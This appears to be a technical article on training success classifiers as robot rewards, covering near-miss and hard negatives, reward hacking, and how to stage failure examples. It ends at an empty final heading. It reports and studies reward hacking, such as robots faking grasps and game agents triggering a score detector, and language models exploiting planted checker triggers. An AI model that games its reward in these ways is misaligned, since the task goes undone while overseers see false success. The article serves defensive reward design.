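# Hard negatives and near-miss states in learned success classifiers for robots

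## What a success classifier is and how it serves as a robot's reward

A success classifier is a model that takes camera images of a robot at work and returns the probability that the robot has completed its task. An engineer trains it on pictures of finished and unfinished work, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses its output as the robot's reward. The method suits tasks that a person can judge at a glance but can't easily describe in code. However, the training pictures define the task, so the robot may learn the wrong thing if they don't make clear what counts as success.

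### Why camera images make rewards hard to write

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the robot observes a state s, for example a camera image together with the position of its gripper, and takes an action a, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy is the learned rule that picks the action from the state. A reward function r attaches a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the sum

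Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

over the time steps t of an attempt. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, state the problem this way for their software package, which trains policies on real robot arms. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.97 and ten steps a second, a reward of 1 that arrives after five seconds counts for about 0.22 at the start of the attempt, and one that arrives after ten seconds for about 0.05. A faster policy therefore earns more, even if the reward function contains no term for speed.

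In a computer game, the score can often serve as the reward r. On a robot, a few tasks allow a simple formula. Luo and colleagues could reward the insertion of a circuit board using the gripper's position alone, because the gripper held the board rigidly and so its position determined the board's. This stops working when the object can move independently of the gripper. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, tried a reward based on gripper position on a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box. They rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper close to a goal position. The gripper moved there in a straight line, and the cloth did not end up draped over the box. In this task, gripper position is a correlate of success, meaning a feature that accompanies success in the examples but is not part of what the task requires.

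Engineers have worked around the problem with extra sensors. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking fluids, motion capture for tracking objects and accelerometers for reading the state of a door. Each new task needs its own equipment. A program could instead compute success from the camera image, but it would have to locate the objects and then apply a reliable test to them. That means building the perception system that learning from images was supposed to make unnecessary. A person can usually tell by looking whether the job is done, but a training run produces tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, far too many for a person to label. The classifier learns from the person's labels on a limited set of images and then judges the rest.

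### Training on successes and failures

Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes the method in three steps: collect examples of successful and unsuccessful states, train a binary classifier to tell them apart, and run reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward. Examples labeled "success" are called positives, and those labeled "failure" are called negatives. The positives are often goal images, which show the completed task.

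For example, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot arm insert a memory module (a RAM card) into its slot on a motherboard. The arm starts with the module in its gripper and has to line it up with the narrow openings at the two ends of the slot, then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the module in the gripper, and too little leaves it only partly inserted. Success means inserting the module fully without locking it in place, so that it is easy to pull out for the next attempt. Failures include a module that is halfway in, in the wrong slot, or held in the air beside the slot.

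The classifier for this task uses images from two cameras on the robot's wrist. Because the cameras move with the gripper, a firmly held module should appear at about the same place in the image whether or not it is in the slot. Most of the evidence is therefore in the module's surroundings, which show how much of the module stands above the slot and which slot it is.

Training turns the labels into a numerical penalty. Write y = 1 for a positive, y = 0 for a negative, and p for the probability of success that the network assigns to the image. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss,

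L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

where log is the natural logarithm. For a positive only the first term survives, and the loss falls as p rises towards 1. For a negative only the second survives, and the loss falls as p drops towards 0. Suppose the picture shows a half-inserted module. If the network gives it p = 0.9, the loss is 2.3, and if the network gives it p = 0.01, the loss is 0.01. Training repeats this over all the examples and adjusts the network to bring the total down.

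Goal images alone are not enough to train the classifier with this loss, because a network that returned p = 1 for every image would fit them perfectly. Only the negatives push p down, and the recipe doesn't specify where they should come from. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) described this as a weakness of the approach in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, noting that it is unclear how to sample negatives correctly and that a policy can learn to exploit the resulting classifier.

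### Turning a probability into a reward

Engineers commonly convert the classifier's output into a reward in one of two ways. The first takes the logarithm:

r(s) = log p(success | s).

A probability never exceeds 1, so this reward never exceeds 0. At p = 0.9 it is about −0.11, and at p = 0.01 about −4.6. The second way gives a reward of 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Luo, Xu and colleagues use this kind of reward for the memory module. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's LeRobot library has a similar option, which returns 1.0 when the success probability for the last frame of a video is above a set threshold and 0.0 otherwise. The model behind that option scores a recording against a written task description, but the conversion to a reward is the same.

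| p(success \| s) | log p | Thresholded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.51 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |

The logarithm has a theoretical justification, which Fu and colleagues worked out. They treat completion of the task as an event that has some probability at each step. Adding up log-probabilities over an attempt is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so a policy that maximises the plain sum tries to make the event occur at every step. That suits a continuing task, such as balancing on a unicycle. A memory module has to go in only once, and for such cases they derive a different rule, in which the value of an action is

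log( p + (1 − p) · E[e^V] ),

with V the value of the next state on the same logarithmic scale. Either the event happens now, with probability p, or it does not, and then the chance that it happens later is what counts. When p is always exactly 0 or 1, this leads to the same policy as a reward of 1 on first reaching the goal, after which the attempt ends. The two kinds of reward are closer relatives than they look.

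Using log p as the reward can guide the robot before it has ever succeeded. Singh and colleagues observe that log p often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so the policy receives a higher reward for getting nearer. A thresholded reward stays at 0 until the robot first crosses the threshold, which is one reason Luo, Xu and colleagues pair it with human demonstrations and corrections. But log p does not always rise smoothly. A neural network's output can jump after a small change in the image, and log p then behaves much like a thresholded reward. To reduce these jumps, Singh and colleagues use mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images, weighted 70 to 30 for example, with their labels blended in the same proportion.

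Other systems give partial credit through a separate model. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far along a task is and adds the discounted change in that estimate to the reward at every step. It also keeps a reward for completion, so it still needs a way to determine whether the robot has finished.

The table also shows the problem with scoring a failure too highly. Suppose the classifier gives a fully inserted module 0.99 and a half-inserted one 0.9. Under the logarithmic reward, going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 per step, while going from 0.01 to 0.9 adds 4.5. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to bring the module to the slot but little to push it all the way in. With a threshold of 0.5, it has no incentive to finish the insertion, because both states earn the same reward.

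A false positive is a failure that the classifier labels a success, and a false negative is a success that it labels a failure. With a thresholded reward, a false positive gives the robot the full reward for a task it has not completed, and a false negative gives it no reward for a task it has completed. Papers on failure detection sometimes use the terms the other way round because their detectors look for failures. In those papers, a "false positive" is a successful run flagged as a failure, which would be a false negative for a success classifier.

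### What a set of goal images leaves open

A classifier can represent goals that a single goal image can't. Singh and colleagues chose one of their tasks to show this. Their robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf with several open. If the reward were based on how closely the scene matched a picture of the book in the left slot, the robot would always head for that slot, even when it started on the right. A classifier can return a high probability for many different-looking scenes. The researchers gave theirs success examples in more than one slot, and the policy they trained with it usually put the book into the nearest slot.

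The same freedom creates an ambiguity. Suppose every goal image for the memory task shows a module fully seated in the slot nearest the processor, with the gripper closed around its upper edge. These images fit the rule "a module is fully seated in that slot", but they also fit "a module is fully seated in some slot" and "the gripper is low over the board". The "some slot" rule is right for the bookshelf but wrong for the memory module, and the goal images alone can't distinguish the two kinds of task.

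More goal images, taken under different lighting or with the module gripped slightly differently, can rule out definitions of success that are too narrow, such as one that depends on a particular shadow. They cannot rule out a definition that is too broad, because every true success also fits it. The classifier needs failures to do that, but most failures are of little use. A picture of an empty slot with the arm parked well away from the board is a failure under all three rules, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A picture of a module seated in the wrong slot eliminates the "some slot" rule, and a picture of the gripper low over the board with the module only halfway down eliminates the rule about the gripper.

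### Near misses and hard negatives

These useful failures are called near misses: failure states that resemble success in most respects but lack at least one condition of the task. The term comes from Patrick Winston's 1970 work on learning structural descriptions, in which a program learned concepts such as an arch from scenes of toy blocks. Winston taught it with examples that just failed to be arches, so that the small difference pointed to a relation an arch must have.

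Whether a state is a near miss depends on the task and on nothing else. A module halfway into its slot is one whatever classifier is in use, or if there is no classifier yet. A hard negative, by contrast, is a failure state that the current classifier scores as probable success, so the label belongs to a state and a classifier together. If the engineer adds the state to the training set as a negative and retraining brings its score down, it stops being a hard negative. (With a threshold of one half, every hard negative is also a false positive. A stricter threshold would keep some of them from earning a reward.)

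Hard negatives and near misses overlap a good deal, since classifiers tend to get wrong the states that look nearly right, but a state can be one without being the other. If a classifier's training set includes plenty of half-inserted modules and it now gives them p = 0.02, a half-inserted module is still a near miss but is an easy negative for that classifier. A hard negative can also be far from success. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) shows a robot that should push a green object onto a red marker. The robot moves its arm in a peculiar way, the object does not reach its goal, and the classifier returns a success probability of 1.0. A person would hardly call this state close to success, but it is a hard negative because the training set contained no negatives of that kind.

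Cross-entropy makes hard negatives valuable as training examples. The slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of success and y is the label, which is 0 for a failure. The slope is therefore ninety times as large at the output for a failure with p = 0.9 as for one with p = 0.01. Adding a thousand pictures of a parked arm, each already scored close to 0, may change the network very little.

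An engineer can list near misses from the conditions of the task before training anything, such as the requirement that the module be in the right slot and all the way down. Finding hard negatives requires running the classifier on failures and reading the scores, and some of them, like the strange arm pose, are failures nobody would have thought to list.

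## How a policy exploits a classifier's false positives

A classifier can do well on held-out images and still produce a bad policy, because reinforcement learning changes which images it has to classify. An engineer chooses the states in a test set, but during training the policy's actions determine the states, and the reward shifts those actions toward states the classifier scores highly. According to Stanford's slides, these states may lie outside the classifier's training data. A policy that earns reward from false positives instead of doing the task is exploiting the classifier, which many papers call reward hacking.

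### How a rare error becomes a habit

Suppose the classifier for the memory task wrongly accepts one small group of states, in which the module sits tilted with only one end pushed into the slot. Suppose also that these make up 1 in 10,000 of the failures the robot meets while it moves more or less at random. A test on 1,000 random failures has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the classifier may then get a perfect score. But a robot that takes ten steps a second passes through 36,000 states in an hour, so on average it will meet the tilted module three or four times. (Neighboring frames look alike, so these visits may come in one cluster, and some hours will have none.)

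A few accidental visits to the tilted state are enough to start a feedback loop. The classifier labels the state a success, and the learning algorithm records a reward of 1 where almost every other step gave 0. The algorithm raises its value estimates for the actions that led there, and then for the states a few steps earlier. The policy then takes those actions more often, which produces more rewarded examples. After enough rounds, most attempts end with a tilted module. The classifier hasn't changed and still labels all 1,000 of the engineer's pictures correctly, but it may now be wrong about nearly every state in which an attempt ends.

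A policy can't start exploiting a false positive until it has reached one by accident. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) makes this point about language models, which developers often train with a program or second model that marks each answer right or wrong. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In one of those studies, researchers deliberately built false positives into a checker for arithmetic problems. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed sets of answers understate the number of exploitable errors, though they add that nobody has measured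 this directly during reinforcement learning.

A robot policy can exploit false positives while also getting better at the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that training with a reward model that looks accurate overall can raise both the success rate and the rate of acting on the wrong object.

### Why stopping early can pay more than finishing

The discount factor gives the policy a reason to prefer a near miss even after it has learned to do the task. Suppose the robot can have the module halfway into the slot by step 10, while pushing it all the way down without tilting it takes until step 40. The reward is 1 when the classifier first accepts a state, and the attempt ends there. With γ = 0.97, if the classifier always accepts the half-inserted module, stopping there is worth

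0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74,

and inserting the module fully is worth

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30.

The near miss is worth 2.5 times as much as the success. Even if the classifier accepts it on only half of the attempts, its expected value is 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the success. The two options break even at an acceptance rate of 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. Because acceptance ends the attempt, a robot that stops at step 10 also gets no practice at the remaining thirty steps.

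Letting the attempt continue doesn't remove the near miss's advantage. If the robot holds still and receives a reward at every accepted step of a long attempt, both values grow by the same factor, 1/(1 − 0.97) ≈ 33.

Early in training, the comparison favors near misses more strongly because the policy rarely completes the insertion. If it succeeds on one attempt in 20, trying for full insertion is worth about 0.015, less than the 0.018 for a near miss that the classifier accepts on one attempt in 40.

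A policy does not always exploit an unreliable false positive. In the arithmetic study, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to the trigger's small advantage over other answers. A language model trained this way gets one reward per answer and no bonus for finishing early. A trigger that works half the time is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and a model that already solves most of the problems would score lower by using it. Without discounting, the robot would also do better to avoid the near miss, which would be worth 0.5, compared with 1 for the success. With discounting, the near miss in the memory example is worth more than the success, even though the classifier accepts it only half the time, because the robot reaches it thirty steps sooner.

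One obvious response is to raise the score a run needs to count as a success. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning method whose test tasks include RAM insertion, gives a reward only when the classifier's score is above 0.85. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language reward model, which scores a robot recording against a written instruction, and counts a run as successful only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labeled runs, this produced far fewer false positives than asking the model for a plain yes or no. A stricter threshold removes failures with middling scores, but not a half-inserted RAM module that scores 0.95. If the policy can reach that state, it is still rewarded for doing so and learns to repeat it.

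### Near misses and unfamiliar states

The two kinds of false positive have different causes. Some are near misses, such as the half-inserted module. Others are states unlike anything in the training set, such as the odd arm pose to which Singh's classifier gave a success probability of 1.0.

A classifier accepts near misses when its training images leave too wide a gap between success and failure. If every positive shows a fully seated module and every negative shows one held above the board, any cut-off between those heights fits the data, including one that a half-inserted module passes. Adding half-inserted modules as negatives rules out those cut-offs, so the classifier has to rely on the small visual differences between half-inserted and fully seated modules.

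The same negatives may do nothing about unfamiliar states. To see why, take a very simple classifier that computes a raw score

z = w₁d + w₂u + b

and converts it to a probability. Here d is how deep the module sits, and u measures something that appears in none of the training images, for example how much of the view a loose cable blocks. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w₂ is (p − y)u. Since u = 0 in every training image, this slope is always zero, and w₂ keeps whatever value it had when training began. Five hundred pictures of half-inserted modules will change w₁ and b, but there is no cable in those pictures either, so w₂ stays where it was. If w₂ happens to be positive, a cable that blocks enough of the view can push the score over the threshold with no module in the slot at all.

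An image network's internal features overlap, so training on near-miss negatives also shifts its scores for unfamiliar images. But no training example determines the direction of that shift, so an engineer can't count on those scores to fall.

The classifier errors a policy finds probably depend on its initial behavior. A policy that begins by copying human demonstrations passes through half-inserted states on nearly every attempt, because a module has to be partly inserted before it is fully inserted. Odd arm poses that the classifier mistakes for success are a greater risk for a policy that begins with random movements.

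Some false positives persist however many negatives are added, because the camera image doesn't show the missing condition. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The judges were people, but a classifier limited to the same camera view would have the same problem. If a failure and a success produce the same image, labeling one "failure" gives the classifier contradictory examples, and adding a second camera would help more.

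### How false positives and false negatives compare

According to *RoboReward* (2026), scoring a failure too high can teach the policy the wrong behavior, while scoring a success too low leaves it with less to learn from. As an example of the second error, the paper describes a robot that pulled a drawer open but received only 2 points out of 5 from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, argue that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. A false positive encourages the policy to return to a state that doesn't complete the task. After a false negative, the policy can still learn from other, rewarded successes, although it may learn more slowly and end up with a worse solution. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a target position, randomly flipping rewards to create either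 false positives or false negatives. The arm still learned with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance dropped sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

Part of that difference comes from how rare success is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are true successes. A 10% false-negative rate removes 2 of the 20 real rewards, while a 10% false-positive rate adds 98 false ones. Equal error rates can therefore produce very different numbers of errors, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

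For purely random errors, the simplest theory treats the two kinds alike. Write ρ₊ for the false-positive rate and ρ₋ for the false-negative rate. On average a success then earns 1 − ρ₋ and a failure earns ρ₊, so the difference from which the policy learns is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

False positives and false negatives reduce J by the same amount, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. But they cite a code-writing experiment in which false positives lowered scores more at the same J. With J = 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 under an error-free checker. The gap between the two error types is modest, but random false positives may matter more on a robot if acceptance ends the attempt. Even with a false-positive rate of 1% per step and independent errors, a false positive would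 end about a third of attempts before step 40.

The danger is greater when the errors stay in one place, because the policy can return to them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, came closer to this situation with agents in video games and simulated navigation. In one version, they removed the reward from a percentage of the states that should have earned it, and in another they kept all the correct rewards but added a bonus of 0.1 at a percentage of locations on the map. The false bonuses lowered the final score more than the deletions did, even though each bonus was small and the agent could collect it only once.

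Huang and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, treating the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal and deriving an upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Overestimates raise this limit, while underestimates don't affect it. A higher limit allows worse outcomes but doesn't guarantee them, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. The researchers caution that their choice of long tasks with very rare rewards may exaggerate the harm of false positives, and that credit for partly correct behavior can sometimes help an agent explore. Their own results partly reflect this tradeoff. Giving a single reward above a high threshold raised one agent's score from 12.4 to 31.2 in a navigation task, but slightly lowered it, from 0.142 to 0.137, in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

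### When the reward is too strict

A reward model that avoids false positives can fail by giving too little reward. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) built *SOLE-R1*, a video-language model that estimates a robot's progress at each step, and used that estimate as the only reward. The robots began with random actions and had no demonstrations. Across 40 tasks in simulation and on a real arm, they reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini.

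Schroeder and colleagues sorted the failed training runs by comparing perceived success, the highest progress the model predicted, with true success, the highest true reward the policy achieved. They call a run reward hacking if perceived success was high and true success was low. They call it signal-limited if both were low, because the policy never found enough reward to learn from. Most failures under GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward hacking, while most under SOLE-R1 were signal-limited.

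The team also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model missed a contact or a change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the camera view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Model relied on cues that resemble success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
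| Model reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Each column breaks down one model's failures, so false successes made up 9% of SOLE-R1's failures, not 9% of all its attempts. The sample is small and the model's own developers sorted the failures, but the gap between 9% and 35% or more fits the pattern in the training runs.

When the camera doesn't show clearly whether an object is grasped or fully inserted, SOLE-R1 tends to predict low progress. Schroeder and colleagues observe that this can leave near misses without credit, even though the robot has to pass through them to succeed. In the runs with too little signal, robots hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle without getting any further.

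An engineer can still label a half-inserted module as a failure. Once the policy has completed the insertion a few times, the learning algorithm passes credit back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.97, a half-inserted module thirty steps from completion then has a value of 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40, even though the classifier gives it no reward. The first few successes are hard to reach, but human demonstrations or a separate progress reward can help without teaching the classifier to accept unfinished work.

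Schroeder and colleagues also retrained their model without its recordings of real failed and clumsy attempts, but kept artificial failures made by playing parts of successful recordings backwards. Reward hacking increased substantially, as policies learned to hover near the target or line objects up without finishing the task. They argue that this happened because reversed recordings cover too few of the ways a robot can fail.

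### Rewriting the instruction to remove false positives

An engineer can try to reduce a vision-language reward model's false positives by rewording the task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* with Qwen3-VL-8B, which received video of a robot and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. They first showed the problem on a simulated arm that had to place a nut on a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never truly succeeded. The model also missed nearly all successes. On demonstrations of the same task, it accepted 5.3% of unfinished clips and only 0.6% of finished ones, so J was slightly negative and the reward favored failure.

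Their remedy starts from three expert demonstrations per simulated task. They cut each into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive moments, and label each clip by whether the task is complete in its last frame. A second vision-language model sees the current instruction, its error rates and some of the misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. The system keeps the new wording if it raises

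(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted).

The weight of 0.01 makes the scoring very strict. Rejecting every success lowers the score by only as much as one extra percentage point of false positives, and an instruction that leads the model to reject everything scores 1.00 out of 1.01. The search tends to get stuck at such instructions, so the researchers ran it ten times per task and kept the best result.

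| Simulated task | Failures accepted, before → after | Successes accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The new wording for the can task requires the can to sit fully and stably in a compartment and the gripper to have released it. These conditions effectively rule out the near misses that the original instruction did not exclude.

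Policies trained with the new instructions did better on both the can task and the square-nut task, even though the new square-nut instruction rejected 93.3% of the successful clips. This supports the view that a policy can tolerate many false negatives. However, training used one judgment at the end of each attempt, where success may be easier to recognize than in a clip that stops just after completion. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the new wording gave a success rate about 20% higher than the original after roughly 100 attempts, and did as well as a reward based on the arm's measured position.

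The 0% figures need more caution because Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same demonstrations they used to choose the wording. They acknowledge that the method could overfit to so few examples. One of their alternative instructions for closing a box requires the box to be off the table, which isn't part of the task. The failures in these clips are also all unfinished moments from successful runs, such as a can on its way to the right container, and none shows a can in the wrong one.

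## Choosing and staging near-miss negatives before training

Which near misses an engineer stages before training matters more than how many. A classifier with only two inputs shows why.

### How one near miss isolates a feature

Suppose the classifier for the memory task received two numbers instead of camera images. The first, s, is 1 if the module is fully seated and 0 otherwise. The second, g, is 1 if the gripper is at the slot and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes

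z = w₁s + w₂g + b

and accepts the state as a success if z is above 0. Many choices of weights would separate the successes from the failures. A maximum-margin classifier uses the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. To find it, training looks for the smallest weights, measured by w₁² + w₂², that give every positive a score of at least 1 and every negative a score of at most −1.

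The training set starts with one positive, (1, 1), a seated module with the gripper at the slot, and one negative, (0, 0), an arm parked away from the board. Both features change between the two examples, so the classifier gives them equal weight, with weights (1, 1) and bias b = −1. A half-inserted module with the gripper at the slot is the state (0, 1). It scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which puts it on the boundary.

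The training set now also includes (0, 1) as a negative. It differs from the positive only in s, but its score must be at least 2 lower, so w₁ has to be at least 2. The smallest weights that satisfy this are (2, 0), with the bias still at −1. The gripper's position no longer affects the score, and the half-inserted module scores −1.

Real images contain more than one correlate. With k of them, all 1 in the positive and all 0 in the negative, each of the k + 1 features gets a weight of 2/(k + 1). A near miss that shows every correlate but no seated module then scores

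2k/(k + 1) − 1 = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

This is 0 with one correlate, as before, but 0.6 with four, so the classifier accepts the near miss. The four might be the gripper's position, its shadow on the board, the bend of its cable and how much of the slot the gripper hides.

A single prominent correlate can raise a near miss's score as much as several ordinary ones. If g ran from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, the near miss would score 0.8, the same as with nine ordinary correlates. In a camera image, the gripper may fill a third of the frame while the gap under a half-inserted module is a few pixels high.

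In this example, a near miss can also pass a strict threshold, because longer training with cross-entropy tends to make all the scores larger. If they grow in proportion until the positive scores 5, a probability of 0.993, the near miss with four correlates scores 3, a probability of 0.95.

### Changing one condition at a time

The near miss works so well in this example because it matches the success in everything except s. Suppose the operator stages a half-inserted module with the gripper and its shadow in their usual places, but with the cable bent differently and more of the slot in view. This picture has only two of the four correlates. Adding it as a negative removes the weight from those two and leaves it on the others:

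| Negatives in the training set | Weight on "seated" | Weights on the four correlates | Score of a near miss with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked arm | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Parked arm, and a near miss with two correlates | 0.67 | 0, 0, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Parked arm, and a near miss with all four | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |

The practical rule is to change one condition of the task and keep everything else as it looks in a success. The engineer then doesn't have to identify every feature that correlates with success. For example, if the operator photographs the seated module, raises it two millimeters and photographs it again, the lighting, the cable and the shadow stay nearly the same.

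The memory task has several conditions, and each needs its own near miss. Let r be 1 if the module is in the right slot and d be 1 if it is all the way down. If the only near miss in the training set is a module halfway into the wrong slot, which fails both conditions, the classifier again splits the weight equally, and a module fully seated in the wrong slot scores 0. If the set instead contains one negative that fails only r and another that fails only d, the weights become (2, 2) and the bias −3, so a state scores above 0 only if it meets both conditions.

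Negatives closer to success narrow the range of failures that a classifier wrongly accepts. Suppose a module travels 5 mm from first contact to fully seated, and a maximum-margin classifier judges success by depth alone. It places its cut-off halfway between the deepest negative and the shallowest positive. If every negative shows the module at 0 mm, the cut-off is 2.5 mm, and the classifier accepts a module that is only 3 mm down. Adding a negative at 2.5 mm moves the cut-off to 3.75 mm, and adding one at 4 mm moves it to 4.5 mm, though the classifier still accepts failures between 4.5 and 5 mm.

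Image resolution limits which near misses are usable. Luo and colleagues crop each image to the area of interest and shrink it to 128 × 128 pixels for the network. If the crop spans 10 cm, each pixel covers about 0.8 mm, and a module that stands 1 mm too high differs from a seated one by little more than a pixel. The engineer should therefore judge near misses from the shrunken crop, not the original photograph. If a person can't tell a near miss from a success at that size, a tighter crop or another camera will probably help more than additional labels.

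Luo and colleagues used different cameras for different tasks. For a solid-state drive, which has to fit at both ends, they added a side camera to the two on the wrist, and for a USB plug they used only a side camera.

### Training sets that teach the wrong feature

The USB task shows how easily a correlate of success can get into a training set. The robot has to pick up a loose cable, push its plug fully into the port and let go. If an operator records only clean attempts, the gripper opens at the port only after a good insertion. If the operator also leaves out the start of each attempt, before the robot has grasped the cable, the gripper is open in every positive and closed in every negative. An open gripper is much easier to see than the depth of a plug, so a classifier may learn little else. The policy could then get its reward by dropping the cable.

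Luo and colleagues apply a small penalty to gripper actions to discourage unnecessary ones, but one small penalty wouldn't outweigh a reward of 1. The better remedy is to stage two negatives with the gripper open, one with the plug halfway in and one with the plug lying beside the port. Because the task requires letting go, the set also needs a negative with the plug fully inserted and the gripper still closed.

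Staging can introduce its own correlations between the label and irrelevant details of the scene. Suppose the operator records successes in the morning with a lamp off and near misses in the afternoon with it on. The classifier can then use the lamp to reject the afternoon's images, and may still accept half-inserted modules when the lamp is off. The same can happen if a hand holds the module in place for the near misses and stays in the frame. The simplest precaution is to alternate between successes and near misses in the same session. In *PAKT*, an operator guided the arm by hand to record demonstrations, with their hands outside both wrist cameras' views. Keeping hands out of view is also a good precaution when staging failures by hand.

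In the memory task, gripper height is the hardest correlate to separate from success. As long as the gripper holds the module firmly in the same place, its height indicates the module's depth, and a classifier that relies on gripper height will make no mistakes. But if too much force tilts the module in the grip, the gripper can reach its usual final height while one end of the module is still up. An operator can stage this state by deliberately pressing down off-center.

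Varying the grip in the successful examples can also help. During policy training, Luo and colleagues periodically return the module to a fixture and grasp it again to vary the grip. If the operator also does this while recording positives, they will include seated modules with the gripper at several heights, so its exact height will predict success less well.

A labeling method can also build the correlate into the labels. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide from a reinforcement learning software library, describes two ways to label images from a Franka robot arm. A person can label frames with the keyboard, or, for tasks with a fixed target, the software can label a frame as a success if the gripper has reached a preset pose. The second method saves work, but it would label a tilted module as a success if the gripper were at the target pose, and the classifier would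 learn to accept the near miss that matters most. Automatic labels of this kind are safe only if the gripper's pose determines whether the task is complete, and in that case a formula based on the pose could replace the classifier as the reward.

### Correlations that ordinary runs never break

When a correlate and success always occur together, s = g in every training image. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is (p − y)s for w₁ and (p − y)g for w₂, so the two slopes are equal and training changes both weights by the same amount at every step. Adding thousands of such images will not shift any weight from the gripper to the module.

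An experiment with a video game shows this happening in a trained network. Stuart Armstrong described the game in a LessWrong post. The experiment's reward model learns from labeled images, much as a robot's success classifier does. Small human figures enter from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right side of the screen. Each rescue makes a yellow score bar at the top grow. One key drills through an obstacle. Another blows up the leading figure and any others nearby, and a large yellow frowning face appears as a reprimand.

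Armstrong trained a reward model to recognize rescues from the frames just before and after them. Its accuracy on held-out examples was close to perfect, but it had mostly learned to detect the growing bar. The frowning face covers the bar with yellow, and the model scored the face higher than a real rescue. A policy trained on this reward blew up the figures one after another. Armstrong then added the policy's highest-scoring states to the training set as negatives, as Stanford's slides also recommend. A new policy trained on the corrected reward pressed the drill key continually, which is close to the best strategy in this game.

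A commenter on Armstrong's post tested the original and corrected models on two kinds of artificial frames. In one, the bar grew but nobody was rescued. The original model gave these frames a score of 0.578 and the corrected one 0.597, so the negatives had not reduced its reliance on the bar. In the other, a figure was rescued but the bar stayed still, and both models scored these frames near 0. The pattern held for every number of negatives the commenter tried, up to 720. The commenter attributes this to the negatives coming from actual play, in which a rescue always moves the bar. The extra negatives could teach the model to reject the frowning face, but not to distinguish a rescue from a growing bar.

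Artificial positives did better. The commenter altered frames of real rescues so that the bar stayed still, labeled them as successes and retrained the model. As few as 40 of these frames raised the score for rescues with a still bar above 0. Across the numbers tried, they also lowered the score for a growing bar without a rescue from 0.516 to 0.191, even though the commenter had never labeled such a frame as a failure. In the two-feature example, training on (1, 1) and (1, 0) as positives and (0, 0) as a negative again gives the weights (2, 0). A success without the correlate can therefore have the same effect as a near miss with it.

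This informal test was reported in a forum comment, and its lesson applies only partly to robots. The corrected reward produced a good policy despite misidentifying rescues, because in the game the score bar never grows without a rescue. A reward model's errors need not harm training if they involve only combinations that the policy can't reach and the setup stays the same. If someone moved the score bar, the model would probably fail.

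The same reasoning helps an engineer decide which states to stage for the memory task. Clean demonstrations almost never show the gripper at its final height with the module not fully seated, but a policy can easily reach that state, so it belongs in the training set. Staging a seated module with the gripper far away is less urgent because the robot holds the module until the attempt ends.

### Staging and labeling the examples

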